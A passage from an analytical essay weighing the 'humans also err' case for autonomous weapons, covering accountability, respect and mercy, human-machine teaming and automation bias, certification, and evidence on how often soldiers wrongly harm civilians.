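The lawyer Rebecca Crootof, whose *War Torts* (2022) Bo quotes, proposes filling the gap with compensation. A tort is a wrong for which the person who caused it must pay damages. In many countries, people who do dangerous things, such as using explosives, must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Under her proposal, states would likewise pay for wrongful harm in war without anyone having to prove that a particular person was at fault.

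This avoids much of Sparrow's dilemma. No officer goes to prison for something they couldn't control, and the victims still have someone to claim against. It also treats soldiers and machines alike, which gives a state a reason to use whichever kills fewer people wrongfully. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state must pay $200,000 for each wrongful death, and that its soldiers would cause 40 in a campaign and its machines 25. The state would save $3 million by using the machines. If the machines turned out to cause more wrongful deaths than soldiers, it would lose money by keeping them. The claims would also create a record of wrongful deaths caused by both soldiers and machines, which researchers badly need.

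It would be hard to get states to agree to a scheme that would cost them money and then to investigate claims against themselves honestly. A rich state might also treat the payments as a minor cost of doing business. And money alone would not give bereaved relatives everything Sparrow thinks they are owed, which includes knowing who was responsible and what their reasons were.

How much this matters depends on what accountability is for. Harvard Law School quotes a warning that without accountability there is "no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims". Deterrence and retribution are different purposes. If accountability matters only because it prevents future deaths, the lack of it is not really a separate objection, because any loss of deterrence will eventually show up in the number of people wrongfully killed. Heller mostly treats accountability this way.

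Deterrence can improve the behaviour of the people who design, buy and launch an autonomous weapon, though it can't directly improve the behaviour of the weapon itself. If none of these people faces consequences for the weapon's errors, they may stop looking for the causes. A short trial wouldn't reveal this, because the missed improvements would take years to add up. A comparison of machines with soldiers should therefore cover who investigates errors and who has the power to withdraw the weapon, as well as how many errors occurred in the trial.

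Sparrow thinks accountability also matters for its own sake. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that accepting responsibility is the least an army owes its enemies. Many bereaved families would agree that it matters who did it, even when a trial would save nobody else. But it's hard to see how respect for civilians could justify the 15 extra deaths in the last example. The civilians who would die have the most at stake, and few of them would choose to die so that someone could be held responsible. If the two methods killed almost the same number, the case for the one that left somebody answerable would be much stronger.

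### Respect for the person killed

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a person should decide afresh each time whether to kill. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns says that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision", even if it is more accurate than a human being. If a machine decides, he argued, the victim becomes an object for mechanical processing and loses any hope that the attacker might show mercy. But Heyns also wrote in 2013 that if robots could be made to obey the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them.

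In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow tries to explain why robots that kill seem wrong even when they are accurate. He concedes to Arkin that machines might be more reliable than people at identifying targets such as warships, tanks and aircraft in a limited area. His objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons and not merely as parts of a situation. A soldier who considers whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have considered this about the person who dies.

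Sparrow then points out a weakness in this argument. People could regard the robot as a tool, in which case the officer who launched it does the killing. That officer doesn't know exactly who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If an attacker can respect the humanity of people killed by a cruise missile, it is unclear why using a robot should make this impossible.

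So Sparrow relies on social convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is still a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on social convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found widespread hostility to robots that kill, and infers that most people see their use as deeply disrespectful. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against the weapons "(much) weaker" than critics might like, but considers it strong enough to support a treaty banning them.

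The comparison with corpses has limits. An army loses nothing important by leaving the dead alone, whereas giving up a weapon that spared civilians would lead to more civilian deaths. The respect Nagel describes is also owed to the enemy soldiers whom the weapon attacks, while much of the benefit of greater accuracy would go to civilians. Conventions also change, and if autonomous weapons established a good record, people might start to think it disrespectful to send frightened soldiers instead.

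Sparrow also argues that an army can't excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. Soldiers can always refrain from such killing, so it is reasonable to expect perfection of them, even though they seldom achieve it. Nobody can reasonably expect perfection of a machine, so Sparrow thinks using one makes sense only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters. This is a good reason not to excuse murder just because other armies commit more of it. But soldiers can't choose to stop making honest mistakes, so a lower rate of those seems the right thing to want.

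Defenders might add that the civilians at risk would choose the machines. The historian Brian Williams argued similarly that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow answers that civilians who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right, and their preference can't justify the war. But if the attack will happen by one means or the other, their preference is still good evidence of which wrongs them less.

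### More civilian deaths for the sake of principle

Heller thinks such objections apply equally to weapons that few people want to ban. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet never see the people they kill. The Mark 46 torpedo, from the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range when a helicopter drops it. In barrage fire, soldiers fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular. Victims of long-range attacks usually can't tell whether a person or a machine chose them, and some might prefer a machine because it would not kill them out of racial or religious hatred.

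Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that these comparisons miss what is new. The torpedo looks for a narrow kind of target, while the weapons that worry them would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. Soldiers who fire into an area may not know who is there, but they understand what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. Schwarz and Renic argue that the laws of war developed for people who, though flawed, have this understanding, and that a machine can't take part in law as they do.

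The officer who launches an autonomous weapon also understands what killing means. The difference is how closely that understanding is connected to a particular death. A gunner laying down a barrage decides where and when the shells will fall. An officer who sends a weapon to search a large area for several hours, with a long list of permitted targets, has decided much less about who will die. Limits on area, time and types of target would therefore partly answer this objection as well as make the weapon safer.

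Heller calls it "ethically problematic" to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians, and asks Schwarz and Renic what moral objection would remain if machines made fewer fatal errors.

Critics mostly reply that autonomous weapons should be judged by what they actually do, not by how they might perform in theory. They call the belief that machines will morally outperform people "an article of faith". They also doubt that anyone could simply add up the harms and benefits, because war is not just an engineering problem and much of what soldiers know comes from experience that is hard to measure. They think autonomous weapons could make war more violent and unstable, so refusing them might save lives.

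These are reasons to doubt that the choice will arise, but they don't settle what to do if it does. Schwarz and Renic are right to demand strong evidence before anyone assumes that the choice is real. But if that evidence came, they, like anyone who thinks that machines must never kill, would have to either accept more civilian deaths or give up the absolute objection.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser take a position in between. They think it matters morally that a machine can't act for the right reasons, but say this might well be outweighed if using machines cut civilian casualties in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. On this view, a fall from 10,000 to 9,900 might not be enough. This seems more sensible than either extreme, though it doesn't settle how large a reduction would be enough.

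### Mercy and refusal

Defenders and critics could agree that human judgement matters if it saves lives. A soldier can decline to kill someone he may lawfully kill, and can refuse an unlawful order. Critics doubt that a machine could do either.

Heller discusses an example of mercy that the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to shoot him, and decided to frighten him away instead. Their sergeant objected that they should have killed the man, who would now tell his friends where their trenches were.

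Heller sides with the sergeant, because an enemy who escapes today may kill someone tomorrow. Heller also notes that mercy can't prevent mistakes, since a soldier who thinks he is shooting at a fighter has no reason to spare a civilian. Most soldiers shoot when they are allowed to (90 per cent, according to figures Heller cites from Vietnam). But those figures cover combat in general, so they are weak evidence of how soldiers treat a man who is alone and poses no immediate danger. An army could program a weapon to spare people in that position, but it would have to set the rule beforehand, whereas the soldiers at Anzio changed their minds because of what they saw.

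A soldier's ability to refuse unlawful orders is more important, because a refusal could save many civilians at once. Purves and colleagues argue that it would be much easier to get a machine to carry out an immoral order than to get a person to do so. Heller replies that soldiers often carry out such orders too. In 2023 Heller cited the Early Warning Project's list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed, and concluded that soldiers seem far more likely to obey illegal orders than to disobey them.

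That may be true, but a list of massacres is poor evidence for it. Some of the killers may not have been soldiers acting on orders, and the list leaves out any massacre that a refusal prevented. Even if refusal is rare, it can matter when an order needs many people to carry it out. As an invented example, if each soldier in a unit of 20 had a 10 per cent chance of refusing to shoot prisoners, independently of the others, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one would refuse. The real chance is probably lower, because soldiers tend to follow those around them. One refusal may not stop the others, but the soldier who refused can later testify in court about what happened.

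Heller also thinks that software like Arkin's could make a machine refuse an order to attack civilians. Two people would have to approve any change to the part of the software that contains the laws of war. If this worked, the machine would be more reliable than soldiers, who often obey such orders.

Requiring two people's permission would be a good safeguard against a vengeful lieutenant, but a weak one against a government that wanted a massacre. Such a government could appoint both of those people, or buy weapons without the restriction. It would then need only a few people willing to change a target profile, rather than thousands of soldiers willing to shoot. Autonomous weapons might therefore reduce murders in an army whose leaders want to obey the law, but make them easier in one whose leaders don't. An ordinary comparison of error rates would miss this danger, because the testers would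 give both the soldiers and the machines lawful orders.

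## The case that a soldier alone is the wrong comparison

An army that turns down an autonomous weapon can still give its soldiers the weapon's sensors and recognition software and let them decide whether to fire. The fourth premise of the "humans also err" argument, that the soldiers would otherwise work without the machine, leaves this option out.

Armies already pair people with software. Bo notes that British policy describes human-machine teaming as the "default approach" to military AI, and according to *Conscientious Centaurs*, most concepts for future operations adopt it too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. A team of 20 using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

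Heller thinks critics can overstate this trend, because poorer states may buy autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. But a state that can afford the weapon can usually run the same software with a person approving the targets, unless it is short of people or reliable radio links.

### Centaurs

Scharre calls the choice between humans and machines a false one, and argues that the best systems will combine them. He calls such a team a "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. He explains in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) why the two might complement each other. Machines are fast and precise but "brittle", meaning they often fail badly outside the conditions their designers planned for. People are slower and less consistent, but they adapt better to surprises.

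Scharre's main example is chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people play with a computer's help. Scharre wrote in 2016 that these teams beat both people and computers playing alone. The computer caught blunders, while the person managed the strategy and chose among different programs' suggestions.

Chess supports the argument only weakly, as one of Scharre's own footnotes shows. When players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing to the computer's play and might even introduce errors. Scharre expected the same to become true of longer time limits as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. But chess has fixed rules and no civilians, so a person's ability to cope with surprises matters much less than it does in war.

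Scharre more usefully distinguishes three roles that people can play in an attack. An essential operator is needed for the weapon to hit its target, a moral agent judges whether the attack is right, and a fail-safe can stop it if something goes wrong. Machines can take over the first role without taking over the other two. For example, a life-support machine keeps a patient alive, but people decide whether to continue the treatment.

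The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at military bases, divides the work between machines and a human operator. Radars track the incoming rounds, and software marks out areas around friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire. The operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. C-RAM is good evidence that this arrangement can work even when there is little time, though it doesn't show how many mistakes the operators prevent.

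### Precision without autonomy

Better sensors and software can save civilians by helping an attacker identify and hit the right target. That is a benefit of precision, whereas a benefit of autonomy would have to come from leaving the person out of the decision. Defenders of autonomous weapons often cite precision-guided munitions, which Scharre credits with dramatically reducing civilian casualties. But people chose the targets for those weapons, so their record is evidence only for precision.

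In the following invented example, software searches an area and proposes 1,000 targets, of which 950 are lawful and 50 are not. In the last three rows, a person can reject any proposal but can't add new ones.

| Who decides | Wrongful attacks | Lawful targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers without the software | 80 | 855 |
| Software alone | 50 | 950 |
| Software and a careful person | 20 | 855 |
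| Software and a person who approves almost everything | 48 | 950 |
| Software and a person who distrusts it | 20 | 475 |

The software alone makes 30 fewer wrongful attacks than the soldiers, and a defender might present all 30 as a benefit of autonomous weapons. But it makes 60 fewer than the soldiers when a careful person approves its targets, so removing that person would add 30 wrongful attacks in exchange for 95 more lawful ones. If the person approves almost everything, removing them would add only two wrongful attacks.

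Bo doubts that anyone can neatly divide errors between people and machines. People select and label the data that software learns from, and they decide what counts as suspicious. Some targeting systems, for example, treat regular changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a fighter. The software's output then shapes what the people approving targets see and believe. Bo also cites Kwik's idea of a "forced error", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable.

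This makes it harder to decide whom to blame, but an army can still count a team's wrongful attacks without deciding who or what caused each one. Bo's point is a stronger objection to how researchers usually test people and machines, which is separately. If soldiers alone make 80 wrongful attacks and software alone makes 50, researchers can learn whether the two together would make 20 or 48 only by testing the whole team.

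### When approval becomes a formality

The team's advantage disappears if the person approves whatever the software recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

Better software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who finds a mistake in one of every thousand proposals, rather than one of every twenty, has less reason to keep looking and may miss a serious one.

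Lack of time has a similar effect. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, argues that machine speed and short deadlines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones in combat. If a drone quickly sends the pilot a list of targets, the pilot might rush and miss a civilian aircraft on it.

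The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza to search large databases of suspected fighters and recommend targets. Bo quotes a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, in which one source said that personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. This check might reveal that the software had picked a woman by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a male civilian from a fighter.

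Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post report and say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required in a target under their rules of engagement. If so, the crucial human decision came before anyone looked at a particular target. On either account, knowing that a person approved each strike reveals little about how well the system protected civilians.

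Heller says Israel's reliance on such systems is a significant cause for concern. Bo argues that they have even more potential for error than autonomous weapons, because of the speed and scale of the targeting and the general climate of risk. But an autonomous weapon could work just as fast and on the same scale. If the human approvals of Lavender's targets were as cursory as the source described, removing them would have saved 20 seconds per target but would not have corrected any of the software's mistakes.

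In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the phrase "human in the loop" to evaluate AI. He objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and ignores the decisions people made earlier. It applies equally to a careful analyst with an hour to study a target and an exhausted one with 20 seconds.

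### Experiments on people and machine advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily 135 people would defer to a machine during a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had been. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

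When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The researchers had deliberately made the task confusing, and the participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure, but a weak guide to how often trained targeting staff would do so.

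In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They were then given an answer, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their own. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

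In the easier rounds, the pictures showed enough for people to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the public. This suggests that overtrust isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that military training explains the cadets' lower rate, since the groups also differed in other ways. Before the main test, the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice questions right and the public only 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The researchers adjusted their estimate for practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for every difference.

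The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The adviser was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the tested adviser had been more accurate. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested its software could likewise weaken its operators' scrutiny.

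Civilian studies give some reason for optimism. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. Many participants who showed it were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. When experts did realistic tasks from their own field, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Targeting staff are also experts, but they may have less time than the experts in those studies.

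Advice can also change people's moral judgements. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American cadets who had spent three months working with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When their adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 cadets moved towards that option. The robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

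No group of cadets answered again without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Still, if a person's moral judgement follows whatever advice came last, keeping that person as the "moral agent" may protect civilians less than Scharre hopes, and replacing the robot with a human adviser wouldn't solve the problem.

### When people trust the machine too little

People can also reject good advice, an error that Heller calls undertrust and psychologists call algorithm aversion. War on the Rocks reported in 2022 that it took policy mandates and changes of personnel to get F-16 pilots to switch on, for most missions, a system that automatically prevents crashes into the ground. In a programme to automate parts of air combat, one pilot was turning off the AI before it could do anything.

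Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten of its correct answers, which seems unlikely. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so the total probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer. The researchers also acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it more than distrust of the machine.

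Heller argues that people sometimes make the human-machine team worse by trusting the machine too little. Automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, so when the machine is right, the person is more likely to be the source of error. Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when we can't trust the machine.

But no machine is right every time, and a person doesn't need to be more accurate than the machine to improve its results. Suppose the software proposes *W* wrongful targets and *L* lawful ones, and the person rejects a share *r* of the wrongful ones and a share *u* of the lawful ones. The number of wrongful attacks for each lawful one is then

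*W*(1 − *r*) / *L*(1 − *u*)

For the software alone, the ratio is *W*/*L*. The person therefore improves the ratio whenever *r* is greater than *u*, which means rejecting a larger share of the wrongful proposals than of the lawful ones. Even the distrustful person in the invented example does this, rejecting 60 per cent of the wrongful targets and 50 per cent of the lawful ones. With that person deciding, the army would need 1.8 times as many proposals from the software to attack 855 lawful targets, but it would make 36 wrongful attacks, compared with 45 for the software alone.

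Heller is right in cases where the person can't tell good proposals from bad ones, which could easily happen if they are exhausted or see only the same blurred image that misled the software. He is also right to worry about people who can attack when their instruments give them reason not to, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner. An army could deal with that danger by requiring the person and the software to agree before anyone fires. This would keep a human decision, but it would cause some delay and more missed targets.

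### Certifying the weapon beforehand

M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the moment of attack is often the worst time to ask for human judgement. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people under time pressure and stress can't reliably take in all the information they need. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

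Cummings's alternative is "meaningful human certification", which Heller favours. A senior decision-maker would certify the target and the conditions under which it remains lawful, while manufacturers and the armed forces would certify the weapon, including its safeguards against hacking. Her standard is stricter than Heller's because the weapon would have to outperform people, not just match them. She would also make both manufacturers and armed forces meet international standards, and end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

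Cummings's strongest example is an attack on a fixed target, such as a bridge. Teams of specialists and lawyers may spend days or weeks choosing the target, while the pilot who releases the bomb mostly confirms that the conditions still hold. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do the pilot's job from more than 1,000 miles away and, according to Cummings, far more accurately. But because people choose its target, the Tomahawk is a semi-autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Its success shows that an army can safely do without the pilot, but not that it can safely do without the people who pick the target.

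For the time being, Cummings wanted people to stay in control when targets were moving or unexpected. In 2019, she considered computer vision far too unreliable for the job and said engineers didn't know how to predict its mistakes. But she thought armies would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people in such situations.

Certification can also fail. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had confused it with a warehouse about 500 yards away. The planners had time to think and a review process that should have caught the mistake, while the crew who diverted a missile from a church a month earlier had only seconds. That crew might not have recognised an embassy as easily, but the two cases suggest that careful planning and a final look catch different mistakes.

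An army can therefore certify a weapon and still have someone approve its targets when there is time. If it does, it should certify the person and the software together, because a weapon that passes tests on its own may still perform badly with an operator who trusts it too much.

### Jammed links and short deadlines

Nobody can approve a target if the enemy has cut the radio link. Scharre accepts that this could be a reason to use autonomous weapons, but points out that jamming is seldom total. Capable armed forces will still have some jam-resistant links, though with limited range and capacity, so a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets for machines further forward. Scharre would limit a machine that lost all contact to targets already approved, but would consider letting it use limited force to defend itself, which he calls "fail-dangerous".

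Software can sometimes finish an attack that a person began. As an example of a direct replacement for soldiers, Heller cites a New York Times report on a Ukrainian drone that locked on to its target and then flew itself. If an operator picked the target before the drone locked on, a person still made the choice, and jamming the link late in the flight wouldn't have changed that. Such a drone needs autonomy only if it must find a new target after losing contact, and Scharre doubts that armies need this for offensive missions.

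Sometimes the link works but there isn't enough time. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A large salvo of missiles or rockets could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot, and at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire without waiting for approval. Scharre accepts the need for these systems because they protect ships, vehicles and bases, attack objects rather than people, and have crews on hand to shut them down.

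Attackers on foot are much slower than missiles, so a defender loses little by waiting for a person to approve each shot. Scharre calls the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best". This is a problem for the "humans also err" argument, because fear, anger and confusion are most likely to make soldiers kill the wrong person when they fight other people at close range, where an army usually has the least need to take the decision away from them.

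## How often soldiers attack the wrong people

The first premise of the "humans also err" argument is that soldiers wrongly attack protected people and objects at some rate, *x*. Nobody can show that a machine does better without a rough estimate of *x*. Researchers have published plenty of evidence that soldiers make mistakes, but very few estimates of how often.

### Half, or 70 per cent, of what?

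Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, has spent years studying how American forces harm civilians. His 2018 paper for CNA states, without a footnote, that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. The most likely source is *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study that Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. The 2018 paper cites that study for other findings about Afghanistan.

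Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, gives a higher figure, 70 per cent, in *Guest Post*, an article for Lawfare, but it applies to a narrow set of cases. McNeal considered only operations under US Central Command that staff had planned in advance, using the military's method for estimating collateral damage. Fewer than 1 per cent of these harmed civilians. In those cases, the cause was a failure to identify the target correctly 70 per cent of the time, a weapon malfunction 22 per cent, and a deliberate decision to accept the harm as proportionate 8 per cent. McNeal drew on interviews, court documents, training materials, leaked files and press reports, and called the underlying paper a draft.

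Lewis's half is a share of casualties and McNeal's 70 per cent is a share of incidents, so a bombing that killed 40 people would count 40 times in Lewis's figure and once in McNeal's. Neither figure is an error rate, because neither takes account of the attacks that harmed no civilians. Imagine two armies that have each harmed civilians in 100 attacks, 50 of them because of misidentification. If the first army has made 10,000 attacks and the second 1,000, misidentification caused half the harmful attacks in both armies, but it led to civilian harm in 0.5 per cent of all the first army's attacks and 5 per cent of the second's.

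The share of incidents caused by failed identification can also rise without soldiers getting any worse at identifying targets. If engineers had prevented every weapon malfunction in McNeal's cases, that share would have risen to 70 of every 78 remaining incidents, or about 90 per cent. Similarly, CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent, in major combat in Iraq in 2003, but that share would have been lower if the enemy had killed more Americans.

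McNeal's figures suggest that misidentification led to civilian harm in fewer than 0.7 per cent of the operations, since fewer than 1 per cent harmed civilians and 70 per cent of those cases involved a failed identification. But this estimate leaves out the fighting that matters most to the argument. McNeal says that from June 2009 planners prepared every American air attack in Afghanistan in advance unless troops needed emergency support or a pilot was acting in self-defence, and those exceptions are when people are most frightened and rushed. One special operations task force noticed that civilians were more likely to be harmed when aircraft struck compounds in support of troops. After its commander restricted such strikes, the number of incidents fell dramatically.

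The true rate may also be higher, because the count includes only harm that somebody noticed. In a separate analysis, CNA warns that assessments of harm made from the air tend to be inaccurate, and that official procedures classify fewer of the dead as civilians than would count as civilians under international law. McNeal's rate is also per operation, which leaves out the people whom staff considered attacking and correctly left alone, so it can't show how often staff who looked at a civilian mistook them for a fighter.

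The same CNA analysis found that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft. People chose the targets in both cases. CNA's explanation is that planning and training matter as well as the aircraft, though drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different missions. Whatever the reason, an autonomous weapon could look very good or very bad depending on which group of humans a state chose to compare it with.

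### What American troops admitted in Iraq

Arkin's evidence about soldiers' conduct comes mostly from a survey by an Army mental health team. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. This was the team's first survey to ask how troops treated civilians.

About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants. Wood (2007) explains in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that this meant stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat higher figures for the soldiers alone and compares them with a second survey a year later.

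| Soldiers' answers | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| Had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
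| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

The troops' attitudes were worse than their conduct. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. According to Human Rights First, 17 per cent of each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

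Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts were not acting on them. Pollock was right that holding an opinion is different from acting on it, and someone who didn't agree with a statement may have been unsure. But the 10 per cent had reported things they did themselves, which people usually have reason to play down, even in an anonymous survey.

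The larger problem for Arkin is that none of the acts soldiers admitted to in the table was a killing. The survey is good evidence that many troops felt contempt for Iraqi civilians and that a substantial minority abused them. It doesn't show how many civilians they wrongly killed, or even how often they abused them, since a soldier who kicked one person counts the same as a soldier who kicked twenty. Autonomous weapons would also prevent few of these abuses. Soldiers steal and kick down doors while searching houses and running checkpoints, and an army that used machines to shoot would still need people for that work.

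The survey does support Arkin's view that anger matters. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and so were those who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem. In the 2007 survey, the Mental Health Advisory Team (2008) found that reports of abuse rose over roughly the first nine months of a deployment, and that the amount of combat the soldiers had seen accounted for the rise. An army-wide average therefore hides large differences between a unit that has been ambushed for months and one that has just arrived.

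Training also seems to reduce abuse. Between December 2007 and January 2008, commanders in one brigade led their troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the sessions with 421 surveyed about three months after them. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so less combat after the sessions could explain part of the change. Even so, a state comparing its autonomous weapon with soldiers ought to use soldiers who have had the training.

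### Would a machine have done better?

Defenders also point to well-known disasters, including the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner in 1988, an American aircraft attacking a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and an American drone striking a car in Kabul in 2021. Heller attributes all three at least partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest.

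The Vincennes killed all 290 people on the airliner. The ship's captain had tentatively concluded that the approaching aircraft was hostile, and he kept to this view although crew members suggested more than once that it might be civilian. The operators also disregarded instruments that showed it climbing. A machine with the same data would not have been swayed by a first impression, and it would probably have held fire if its designers had treated a steady climb as evidence against an attack. But the designers would have had to get the rules for identifying a threat right beforehand. The Patriot's designers did not, and in 2003 its computer classified a British jet descending towards its base as a missile.

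The attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz killed 42 patients and staff. American forces had assumed that the building was a Taliban base, and they took its arches as confirmation because a Taliban base nearby had similar ones. Arches are common in the region, so they proved nothing. Software could have accounted for how common they were if someone had collected the data. Without that data, a machine told to find a building with arches in that part of the city might have picked the hospital just as confidently. Arkin's proposed list of protected coordinates would have been a better safeguard than more accurate recognition.

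A machine would probably have done no better in Kabul, where the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of a particular make and model at a particular place, and it found such a car there. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias. The operators had discounted unexpected movement in the compound, and nobody gave enough weight to the American nutrition charity working at that location. An autonomous weapon would have needed a target profile. The obvious one was a car of that make and model at that place, and the car that was hit would have matched it. A rule to abort whenever people appeared nearby might have saved the children, but the operators could have followed that rule too.

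Judging machines by these cases favors the machines, because writers chose cases in which humans failed. A fair comparison would also include all the times a person noticed something odd and held fire when a machine might have attacked. Those times seldom lead to an inquiry. A machine could avoid every famous human error and still kill more civilians through errors of its own, and a comparison that left those times out would not show it.

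### Soldiers in the laboratory

Experiments solve part of this problem because researchers know the right answer in each trial and can count correct decisions as well as mistakes. Heller relies heavily on such experiments.

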